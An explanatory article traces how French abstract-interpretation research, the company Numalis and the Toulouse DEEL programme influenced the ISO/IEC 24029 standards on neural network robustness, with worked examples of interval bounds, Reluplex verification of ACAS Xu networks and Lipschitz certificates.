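# How French and European research programmes shaped neural network robustness standards

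## What a robustness standard is, and what it means to prove robustness

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules someone wrote. Robustness is its ability to maintain its level of performance when conditions change, such as when a picture is darker or a sensor is noisy. Part 1 appeared in 2021 and gives an overview of the available methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques that prove or refute that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set. Part 3, on statistical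 methods, is in the final stages of development in 2026.

France promoted the series, the head of a French verification company edits it, and mathematical proof plays an unusually large role in it. To judge how far French and European research programmes brought this about, readers need to know something about who can contribute text to an international standard and what it means to prove something about a neural network.

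### Who writes the text

Countries belong to ISO and the IEC through national bodies. At ISO, France's is AFNOR and the United States' is ANSI. ISO and the IEC have a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has had a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, since 2017. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. Countries join either as participating members, which do the work and vote, or as observers. In December 2020, shortly before Part 1 came out, ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members. Each participating country has one vote, however many experts it sends.

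Working groups under SC 42 do the drafting, and Working Group 3 handles trustworthiness, which includes robustness. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* sets out the procedure, and ISO/IEC (2026) has just issued a new edition. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) gave its effective date as 5 October 2026. SC 42 therefore wrote Parts 1 and 2 of the robustness series under older editions, and some of the deadlines below may have been different then. The threshold for the main vote was the same, as ISO (2020) already gave it in a guide for committee members.

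A working group consists of experts whom the participating countries appoint individually. Formally, they act in a personal capacity and do not represent the country that appointed them. The separation is limited, though, because the Directives also recommend that experts keep in close contact with their national body, which later votes on the text.

Every project has a project leader, who manages it from first draft to publication, and may also have a project editor, who updates the text between drafts. Both must set aside any national position. The editor must also follow the group's editing instructions, so holding the post is not enough to get a favourite technique into a standard. But the editor revises the text through every round of comments, which probably gives them considerable influence on a subject as specialised as neural network verification, where few delegates can check the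 details themselves.

A text passes through these stages, under the 2026 rules:

| Stage | Document | What moves it forward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary (optional) | preliminary work item | A formal proposal within 24 months, or the item lapses |
| Proposal | new work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, plus experts from at least five of them |
| Preparatory | working draft | Consensus in the working group |
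| Committee | committee draft | At least eight weeks of comments from countries, then consensus |
| Enquiry | draft international standard | A 12-week vote: two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | final draft | A six-week vote with the same thresholds |
| Publication | international standard | Correction of errors only |

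Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition from any important group with an interest in the standard. It does not require unanimity, and the committee's leadership decides whether it exists. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once by up to a year.

A single country has the most influence at the proposal stage. Its national body can propose a new project alone. It then nominates the project leader, and the Directives oblige it to make every effort to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline. Everyone else starts from that text. However, four other participating members must commit experts before the work begins. A proposal and a named editor are therefore evidence of influence, but many countries have to agree on a published standard, and French authorship of a first draft does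 not settle who shaped the final wording.

Technical reports don't go through all of these stages. They are purely informative and contain no requirements, recommendations or permissions. A simple majority of the participating members voting is enough to start or publish one. An international standard can contain requirements, which ISO and the IEC mark with the word "shall", and an auditor can check a product or process against them. Part 1 of the robustness series is a technical report. Part 2, which covers formal methods, is an international standard, so it had to go through the stricter approval process.

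Following an international standard, including its "shall" requirements, is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which writes standards to support EU legislation, including the harmonised standards for the AI Act. It is also tasked with considering SC 42's standards for adoption in Europe, according to *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a data sheet from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body. In November 2025 ILNAS counted 39 standards and 46 projects for SC 42, and 15 standards and 27 projects for JTC 21. SC 42 prepared Part 2 in collaboration with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN committees develop a text together.

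### Robustness, local and global

The general definition of robustness is loose. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 standards and drafts along with some 400 papers, and found broad agreement that robustness means an AI system's ability to keep performing equally well "under any circumstances". It also found that one draft had replaced "ability" with "degree", which makes robustness something one can measure rather than a quality that a system has or lacks. The documents conflict on how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC's quality model for AI treats robustness as one component of reliability, while a 2020 technical report from SC 42 does the reverse.

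Nobody can prove that a network performs well "under any circumstances". A proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs and a statement that is either true or false on that set. Local robustness provides both. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance e, if its decision stays the same for every input within distance e of x. The distance can measure changes in pixel brightness or other kinds of change. ISO/IEC gives the example of a picture that a network correctly classifies as a car, where the network must also classify every rotation of the picture by up to 5 degrees as a car.

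A local robustness guarantee for one picture of a car covers only small changes to that picture, so an assessor who wants to cover a test set of 10,000 images has to check 10,000 separate properties. Local robustness also doesn't require the network's original decision to be correct. A network that mistakes a lorry for a car, and keeps doing so under every small change to the picture, is locally robust at that picture.

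A global robustness property holds over all possible inputs. It cannot simply require the local property at every input, because when inputs vary continuously, any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and a small change can flip the answer for inputs right beside that boundary. People therefore state global properties in terms of what the inputs mean. In an aircraft collision avoidance system, the inputs are quantities such as the distance to another aircraft, and an engineer can write down which values can occur in flight. This is much harder for a photograph, because no single pixel means anything. ISO/IEC observes that assessors verify local properties more often because they are easier to specify.

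Local robustness became a research field because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has made small, deliberate changes to so that the network gets them wrong. Image classifiers turned out to be vulnerable to very small changes of this kind. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain, shifts in brightness or a distorted signal. The distinction affects the choice of method. For rain, testing the network on a large, representative sample of rainy pictures gives a fair estimate of how often it fails. But an attacker will look for any bad input within reach, so a low average failure rate gives little assurance against attack.

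### Testing and proving

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the answers. A failed test disproves the property by finding an input on which it is false. When every test passes, the tester knows that the property holds on those inputs and can make a statistical estimate for similar ones. ISO/IEC states in the introduction to Part 2 that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it takes formal analysis.

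Formal methods work on the whole set at once. The assessor first writes the network down as a mathematical function, then states the requirement as a mathematical claim about that function, and then applies a method to decide whether the claim holds. There are three possible outcomes:

- Proof: the property holds for every input in the set, including all those that nobody ever ran.
- Counterexample: the method produces a specific input for which the property fails.
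- Inconclusive: the method can neither establish the property nor find a violation. The property may be true or false.

An inconclusive result means the method could not determine whether the network is robust. Such results are common and can occur even with a network small enough to check by hand.

### A proof by hand

A simple example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer of two neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

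h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
y = 2·h1 − 0.5·h2

The answer is "yes" if the score y is above zero. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 the neurons give h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1.5, so y = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the answer is "yes". The network is locally robust at this point if the answer stays "yes" whenever each input moves by up to e in either direction.

Abstract interpretation, a formal method from the analysis of ordinary software, computes a guaranteed outer bound on everything a neural network can output for a given set of inputs. Its simplest form replaces each number with an interval and propagates the intervals through the network.

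1. x1 lies between 1 − e and 1 + e, and x2 between 0.5 − e and 0.5 + e.
2. The difference x1 − x2 therefore lies between 0.5 − 2e and 0.5 + 2e, and the sum x1 + x2 between 1.5 − 2e and 1.5 + 2e. As long as e is below 0.25 both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and these are also the ranges of h1 and h2.
3. The score is lowest when h1 is as small and h2 as large as possible: 2·(0.5 − 2e) − 0.5·(1.5 + 2e) = 0.25 − 5e.

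So y is at least 0.25 − 5e, which is above zero whenever e is below 0.05. For any such e, a few lines of arithmetic prove that the decision holds for infinitely many inputs.

The exact answer is a little better. Since ReLU changes nothing here, substituting the inputs directly gives y = 2·(x1 − x2) − 0.5·(x1 + x2) = 1.5·x1 − 2.5·x2. This is lowest when x1 is smallest and x2 is largest, where it equals 1.5·(1 − e) − 2.5·(0.5 + e) = 0.25 − 4e. The decision therefore holds for every e below 0.0625.

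| e | Interval bound on y | True minimum of y | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | Proof |
| 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.01 | Inconclusive, although the decision holds |
| 0.07 | −0.10 | −0.03 | Counterexample at x1 = 0.93, x2 = 0.57 |

At e = 0.06 the interval method cannot rule out a negative score, although no input in the set produces one. Its lower bound of −0.05 requires h1 = 0.38 and h2 = 1.62, which together imply x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.62, but x2 cannot exceed 0.56. The false alarm arises because the method computes a separate range for each neuron without accounting for their shared inputs. It combines the smallest h1, which needs a low x1, with the largest h2, which needs a high x1.

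At e = 0.07 the intervals are no more informative, since the lower bound can be negative whether or not there is a real violation. Running the network on the point x1 = 0.93, x2 = 0.57 gives h1 = 0.36, h2 = 1.5 and y = 0.72 − 0.75 = −0.03. The answer flips to "no", so this point is a counterexample. Testing could also have found the failure, but the inputs that flip the decision fill only about 0.6% of the set, so a hundred random tests would miss all of them slightly more than half the time. At e = 0.06 no number of passing tests would prove robustness.

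Verification gives a lower bound on how much change the network withstands, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, as Wang and colleagues also point out. Here the intervals guarantee safety up to 0.05, the counterexample rules it out at 0.07, and the true limit is 0.0625.

### What happens in larger networks

The gap between 0.05 and 0.0625 is modest because the example has a single hidden layer. With a second hidden layer, the analysis would compute that layer's ranges from the ranges for h1 and h2, including combinations of values that cannot occur. It would again ignore the relations between neurons, so the next layer would start from even looser ranges. The slack accumulates with depth, and the weights can magnify it. After enough layers, the guaranteed range for the score may be too wide to be useful, however robust the network is. More refined kinds of abstract interpretation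 also track some of the relations between neurons, which narrows the ranges but requires more computation.

Exact methods remove the slack. They were easy to apply above because the inputs to both ReLUs stayed positive, which reduced the whole network to one linear formula. A ReLU is undecided if its input can be negative for some inputs in the set and positive for others. The formula then has two versions, and an exact method has to consider both. Ten undecided ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases, and fifty give up to about 10^15. Good solvers discard most of the cases without examining them individually, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. A wider set of inputs leaves more of them undecided.

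ISO/IEC acknowledges in the introduction to Part 2 that formal methods can have trouble with scale, but says they apply to all types of neural network. This is true in a fairly weak sense. Interval bounds can be computed for a very large network, but the result is usually inconclusive. An exact method would determine whether the network is robust if it finished, but it often won't finish on a network that large.

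## From proofs about aircraft software to a French proposal at ISO, up to March 2021

Patrick and Radhia Cousot, two French computer scientists, published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. It became a tool for French aerospace after 2001, when Airbus was planning a new aircraft. Mauborgne, in *ASTRÉE*, recounts that the aircraft would rely more on software, which would be much bigger, and that the cost of testing it was a worry. Cousot (2007) told an industry audience that the A340's primary flight control computer ran 130,000 lines of code in its first version and 250,000 in its second, and that the A380's ran a million.

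### Proofs about Airbus software

Laurent Mauborgne, the Cousots and five colleagues at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris built an analyser called Astrée for this kind of software. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues acknowledged that RNTL, a French public network for software research, paid for part of it.

Astrée proves that C programs are free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list, or storing a number too large for the memory reserved for it. Most of these errors make a program's behaviour unpredictable, so a flight computer must never produce one. This requirement follows from the rules of C, so nobody has to formulate it separately. Astrée does not check whether the software steers the aircraft correctly.

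For every point in the program, Astrée computes an outer bound on the values that the variables can take. If the bound on a divisor excludes zero, no flight can cause a division by zero at that point. If it includes zero, Astrée raises an alarm. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (2007), by Souyris and Delmas, two Airbus engineers in Toulouse, gives an example. Astrée computed that the result of one multiplication lay between about −7 billion and 7 billion. The program then converted the result to a whole-number format that can only hold values between about −2.1 billion and 2.1 billion, so Astrée warned of a possible overflow.

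Such an alarm can be false, like the interval method's alarm in the two-neuron example. Airbus treated zero false alarms as mandatory, since an engineer has to investigate each alarm by hand, which is slow and error-prone. The engineer can't skip any, because Astrée assumes that execution stops if an error occurs. If a program divides by X twice and X might be zero, Astrée reports only the first division and analyses the rest as if X were not zero.

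The ENS team reduced false alarms by specialising Astrée for programs that read sensors and compute commands at every tick of a clock. These programs contain many digital filters, which smooth signals over time. Early versions of Astrée could not bound the filters' outputs tightly, so they raised many false overflow alarms. The team eliminated those alarms by adding a mathematical description of filters to the analyser.

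Souyris and Delmas ran Astrée on an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours on one PC. The first run produced 467 alarms, and 327 remained after they adjusted the general settings. Engineers then had to trace the remaining alarms backwards through the program and give the analyser local hints, which it checks before using.

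ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that the first complete proof without false alarms was for the A340's primary flight control software. A later version, AstréeA, analyses programs that run several tasks at once, and its results show how much the specialisation mattered. Airbus supplied an example of 1.6 million lines. After four years of work with funding from ANR, the French national research agency, AstréeA could analyse all of it, but raised many alarms.

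### Credit for proofs in certification

Airbus could not make full use of proofs until the certification rules provided for them. Makers of aircraft software show that it is fit to fly by following the DO-178 guideline, which the American body RTCA develops jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In December 2011 RTCA issued a new version, DO-178C, with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Applicants who follow the supplement can present proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Engineers call this earning certification credit.

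The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the applicant must justify every assumption, and the method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it is false. Some tests on the flight computer remain compulsory, because a proof about code does not cover the hardware that runs it.

Soundness is hard to achieve because computers round numbers. A flight control program does thousands of operations on rounded numbers in each cycle, and the errors accumulate. The ENS team therefore made Astrée widen its bound at every operation to cover all possible rounding errors, including those in the analyser's own arithmetic.

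### The first verified networks of practical size

In 2010, the Italian researchers Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a way to verify neural networks, but it could only handle networks with up to 20 hidden neurons. American researchers made the field credible to aviation engineers. With a grant from Intel, Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University verified neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in *Reluplex* (2017).

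ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table that occupies more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Its developers had explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues pointed out that this cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

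Their solver, Reluplex, is an exact method. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. A ReLU is not linear, so they represent each one by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, plus the rule that connects them. To check a property they ask the solver for an input that violates it. The search goes like this:

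1. Start from some assignment of values, even if it breaks a bound or a ReLU rule.
2. Repair the violations one at a time. A repair may break something else, which the solver fixes later.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, and search each.
4. Stop when nothing is broken, in which case the values are a counterexample, or when every case ends in a contradiction, in which case the property holds.

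With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoided nearly all of them because splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the kind an aviation engineer might want:

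| Property | Networks | Result | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-ranked advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
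| 4. A second case of an intruder directly ahead: same requirement | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Consistent advice in a given region | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | n/a |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
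| 9. Consistent advice in a given region | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Consistent advice in a given region | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault in which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. On reflection this was acceptable, so the error was in the property. Specifying what a network should do was difficult even here, where every input has a physical meaning.

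They also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five points and for five distances. At one point Reluplex found a counterexample at a distance of 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved robustness at 0.025 in about ten minutes, so the true limit lies between the two. At another it proved robustness at all five distances, taking 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. The global version of the property, which compares two copies of the network over the whole range of inputs, was feasible only on small networks.

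The 2017 Reluplex proofs used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. A strict reader of DO-333 would probably not have accepted the proofs without further work.

In 2018, Timon Gehr, Martin Vechev and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, published AI2, a system that applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. So when work on a robustness standard began, the French had the theory and its best-known industrial success, but the leading results on neural networks came from California and Zurich.

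### Numalis and the French proposal

Arnault Ioualalen, who edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, worked on rounding errors before he turned to neural networks. In his doctorate at the University of Perpignan with Matthieu Martel, he used abstract interpretation to rewrite programs automatically so that their results would be more accurate. Martel had earlier worked on analysing rounding errors with Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot at the CEA, the French nuclear research centre. Souyris and Delmas mention the CEA's tool for this, Fluctuat, alongside Astrée. Ioualalen founded Numalis in Montpellier in the mid-2010s. The company now sells Saimple, a tool for checking the robustness of AI systems.

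Rounding error analysis bounds how far a result can drift when each number going into it is slightly wrong. Local robustness analysis does the same for a neural network's score when each input changes slightly. Much of the same mathematics applies because a neural network is mostly a long chain of multiplications and additions.

Numalis, a French company with a commercial interest in the subject, is the main public source on how the standard began. Its *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) called Part 1 the first AI standard pushed by France, after several years of international coordination. The company was describing its own work, and it used "standard" loosely, since Part 1 is only a technical report. It is still plausible that France promoted the project, because the head of Numalis, Ioualalen, became its editor. Numalis says that he edits all the documents in the series, which SC 42's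 Working Group 3 develops, and that he helps reach international consensus.

The date of the proposal is less clear. SC 42 has existed since 2017, so a proposal made "several years" before March 2021 probably dates from 2018 or 2019. Ioualalen was involved by 6 February 2020, when he spoke at a French conference as an SC 42 expert, according to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen's intervention at AFNET on standardization* (2020). He spoke about using formal methods to validate the robustness of neural networks in systems with high safety requirements. This is close to the subject of Part 2, which ISO published three and a half years later.

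Bezombes, a retired general officer who had written the French military's doctrine on the use of AI, chaired AFNOR's national committee on AI and headed the French delegation to SC 42. He also co-convened the European focus group on AI standards and was organising an SC 42 meeting planned for Versailles in April 2020. In October 2019 he described travel and accommodation costs as a continuous struggle. StandICT, a scheme funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, supported his participation, and he wrote, "Without StandICT, I simply would not have done it."

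This is direct evidence that European research money helped France take part in SC 42, but not that it shaped the text on robustness. Bezombes listed his contributions as definitions of autonomy and automation, a functional view of AI, and work on oversight and the governance of ethics, but did not list robustness. He also described a national strategy for AI standards as still in progress. If the proposal dates from 2018 or 2019, it came before France had finished that strategy and before AFNOR received its state mandate on AI. It was more likely the initiative of a small company and a few experts, who brought it to ISO through AFNOR's committee.

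It is hard to establish who else contributed. ISO/IEC lists no editors or contributing countries on its public page for Part 1, the foreword attributes the text to SC 42 as a whole, and Numalis names no co-editors. The references include a Swedish medical agency's guidelines, a German government study of facial recognition and a British code of practice for testing driverless cars. Experts from those countries may have suggested them, or the drafters may have found them useful.

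### How Part 1 sorts the methods

ISO published Part 1, the 31-page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), in March 2021 and Part 2 in August 2023, although Numalis's website dates them to 2019 and 2021. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text of Part 1 unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

Part 1 describes robustness assessment as a loop. The assessor states the robustness goals, plans the tests, carries them out, analyses the outcome, interprets it, and decides whether the system meets the goals. If not, the assessor returns to whichever step was deficient. Each goal has to specify the domain of the inputs and the metrics. "Robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is not an adequate goal, because a network may meet it fully or not at all depending on the inputs chosen.

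ISO then sorts the available methods into three groups:

| Group | How it works | Example question | Question when conditions change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical | Metrics on a dataset, compared with a threshold | How many units are defective? | How much does the measured performance change? |
| Formal | Proof of a mathematical property over a domain | Does the system always stay within its safety limits? | Are the new conditions still in the domain where the proof holds? |
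| Empirical | Experiment, observation and expert judgement | Is the observed behaviour satisfactory? | Does it remain satisfactory in other scenarios? |

The usual statistical test measures a network's performance on a reference dataset and again on one with changed conditions, such as noisier data. If the drop is small enough, the network counts as robust. Statistical and empirical methods both rely on observation, but they differ in whether another assessor could reproduce the result. Anyone with the same dataset can recompute an error rate, whereas a field trial may depend on subjective judgement. The references for field trials include work on automated border control at Stansted airport and decision support for spraying fungicide on Irish winter wheat.

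ISO does not recommend any single group of methods. It says that no existing method assesses robustness as a whole and that each gives a partial indicator. It also says that statistical approaches are the most common and that formal ones are increasingly used, and it warns that both testing and proof have limits.

### Clause 6 and the annex on abstract interpretation

Clause 6 covers formal methods. It starts from stability, which is how much a system's output changes when its input varies. ISO distinguishes stability from robustness, since a stable system can be consistently wrong and a robust one can be unstable, but it treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness.

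The clause gives two goals for a proof. Interpolation stability, which applies to networks that output a number, means that the output does not swing wildly between neighbouring inputs. The maximum stable space is the largest region around an input in which the network's decision stays the same. In the two-neuron example it extended 0.0625 in each direction. Clause 6 then covers uncertainty analysis for the first goal, and solvers, optimisation and abstract interpretation for the second.

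Reluplex is among the sources for this clause. The full list of references is easiest to consult in the Russian national edition of Part 1, *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022). It has 100 entries, and about 13 of them concern abstract interpretation. Seven of the 13 come from the French tradition:

- the Cousots' papers of 1976 and 1977
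- Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs on linear relations between variables (1978)
- Antoine Miné, of the Astrée team, on a way to track pairs of variables (2006)
- Souyris and Delmas on Astrée at Airbus (2007)
- a paper on validating space software, with the Cousots, Goubault and Putot among its authors (2009)
- Goubault, Putot and a colleague on a more refined kind of bound (2012)

Three more are by Vechev's group in Zurich, including AI2. The list also contains general works on the meaning and correctness of programs, which a statistician writing about neural networks would have little reason to cite, so someone who knew the French work on program analysis well must have contributed. Ioualalen is the obvious candidate, given his training and role, but no public document identifies who drafted which clause.

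Abstract interpretation is also the only assessment technique with its own annex, Annex B, which explains its principle. Solvers and optimisation have none, although the best-known proofs about neural networks in 2017 came from a solver. The other annex covers ways data can be perturbed. The introduction to Part 1 cites the aviation software guideline and its automotive counterpart as examples from fields where verification is part of certification.

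The space given to each topic, however, suggests a more limited French influence. Clause 6 takes up about three pages and Annex B at most one, while statistical methods get about seven. More references concern attacks on voice and audio systems than abstract interpretation. Part 1 also models its testing protocol on clinical trials of medical devices, not on aviation. The French tradition therefore had a visible place in the overview but did not dominate it. It became far more prominent in Part 2, which is entirely about formal methods.

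## DEEL and certification research in Toulouse, from 2018

The DEEL project (DEpendable and Explainable Learning) began in 2018, while SC 42 was taking up robustness. Engineers and mathematicians in Toulouse started working out what evidence would justify putting a neural network in an aircraft, a car or a train. Two Toulouse institutions, the technology institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the AI institute ANITI, run the project with IVADO, CRIAQ and IID, three research organisations in Quebec.

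IRT Saint Exupéry reports that DEEL's first phase, from 2018 to 2023, had a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry, mainly aerospace, cars and rail. The phase produced over 80 publications, eight software libraries (six of them open source) and more than 100 deliveries to industrial partners. Company engineers and academic researchers work in the same place so that industrial problems reach the mathematicians quickly. ANR, which also funded AstréeA, provided part of the money through a French state investment programme, and Canadian and Quebec public bodies contributed too.

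The second phase began in January 2024 and lasts four years. Its goal is still to certify systems that contain AI, and it continues work on robustness, explainability, biased data and uncertainty. The main change is that DEEL now aims to extend its results to text and mixed data, such as images with text.

### The certification workgroup and its white paper

In April 2019 DEEL set up a workgroup on certification. ANITI's *Theme 6* (2020) reports 11 partners from aviation, the car industry, rail and energy, who met for two days every month. In much of the early work, certification experts from different industries and AI experts explained their fields to each other. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) mentions 48 such sessions.

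The main result was a white paper by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Its 28 authors came from Airbus, Apsys, Continental, Renault, Safran, Scalian, SNCF, Thales, the French defence procurement agency (DGA), the aerospace research centre ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry. University researchers took part in the discussions, and the reviewers included an official of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

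Delseny and colleagues argue that existing certification standards don't fit learned components. Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements, turn them into code and check the code against the requirements. But nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers want machine learning for the task. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, and the standards have no objectives for collecting and labelling data or for training.

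Testers of ordinary software check that their tests have run every instruction and every branch, but this measure of thoroughness also stops being useful for neural networks. Nearly all inputs run the same instructions, so a handful of images can achieve full coverage without providing much evidence that the network's outputs are correct.

The rail industry's software standard accepts AI only at the lowest safety level. The car industry went further with SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), a specification for hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a system misinterprets the scene ahead. Delseny and colleagues thought the limitations of machine learning typically fell within its scope.

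They list seven main challenges:

1. Probabilistic assessment: inferring the risk in operation from error rates on a dataset.
2. Resilience: keeping the system safe when the network goes wrong.
3. Specifiability: describing completely what the network should do.
4. Data quality and representativeness: showing that the data match the conditions of use.
5. Explainability: giving operators and investigators information they can use.
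6. Robustness.
7. Verifiability: showing by proof or test that the network meets its requirements.

### Robustness and proof in the white paper

The white paper defines robustness in two ways. Global robustness is the system's ability to perform its intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Local robustness is the extent to which the system gives equivalent responses to similar inputs. The analyst chooses what counts as similar, and Delseny and colleagues warn that the usual distances between pixel values are a poor guide to how similar two images are.

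They wrote that new attacks had broken each published defence against adversarial examples within weeks, so neither adding a defence nor failing to find an adversarial example proves that a network is locally robust. They suggested that robustness methods could first support advisory functions. For critical functions, designers would have to quantify or bound the effect of poor robustness on the whole system.

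One way to get a proof is to verify the network after training, for example with abstract interpretation or Reluplex. Delseny and colleagues note that abstract interpretation can fail to prove true properties, and that Reluplex had numerical limitations and could not handle state-of-the-art networks. They write that "In general, papers address small MLP or small CNNs," but don't put a number on "small". An MLP is a network in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and a CNN is the usual design for images. Delseny and colleagues list scaling formal methods with an acceptable amount of computation as an open challenge, and add that the bounds become uninformative as networks get deeper.

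The other way is to choose a design that makes the property provable from the start. Delseny and colleagues give 1-Lipschitz networks as an example. They had a stake in this approach, since several members of DEEL were developing such networks.

### Networks with a known limit on how fast they change

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does, measured here by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the two-neuron example, by contrast, each input could move by up to e independently of the other.

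Suppose that a network gives each class a score and picks the highest, and that the whole list of scores is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input. For some picture the top score is 3.0 and the second is 1.6. The distance the picture must move before the decision can change follows in four steps:

1. The two scores have to meet, so a gap of 1.4 must close.
2. The smallest change that closes it lowers the top score by 0.7 and raises the second by 0.7, so that both are 2.3.
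3. The length of this change is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99.
4. The scores cannot move further than the input, so the input must move by at least 0.99.

If a network's scores can change by at most L times as much as its input, its decision cannot change within a distance of (top score − second score)/(L√2) from that input. L is the network's Lipschitz constant.

Computing this certificate takes one run of the network and a little arithmetic, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial from the University of Cagliari. The system can therefore compute a certificate for every new input while it is running.

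It is hard to find a small L that is certainly valid. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large. For example, if one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves the first result and doubles the second, the two layers together change nothing, so the true constant is 1. The product of their largest stretches is 2 × 2 = 4, which makes the certificate four times too small, and the error can grow with each added layer.

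Orthogonal matrices avoid this, because they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it in any direction. The hidden layer of the two-neuron network is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2. The output weights, 2 and −0.5, stretch by up to √(2² + 0.5²), about 2.06, so L is about √2 × 2.06, or 2.92. The score was 0.25 above the threshold. The network has only one score, so the √2 in the certificate formula drops out and the certificate is 0.25/2.92, or about 0.086. This is the exact L2 distance to the nearest point where the answer flips.

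DEEL's deel-lip library gives programmers layers of this kind. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), which used the library for all its experiments, describes the resulting networks as 1-Lipschitz by construction, with orthogonal matrices and a function called GroupSort2 in place of ReLU. GroupSort2 sorts neurons in pairs, so (−2, 1) becomes (1, −2), whereas ReLU would return (0, 1). ReLU is also 1-Lipschitz, but it discards changes in negative inputs, which makes it hard for the scores to change as much as the limit allows. This keeps the gaps between scores small, and therefore the certificates too.

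Training pushes the weights away from orthogonality, so the software has to restore it. One standard method replaces a matrix W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), where I is the identity matrix. This changes each stretch factor s to s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step, 0.995 after two and 0.99997 after three. Programs usually stop after a few steps to save time, which leaves the matrix only nearly orthogonal.

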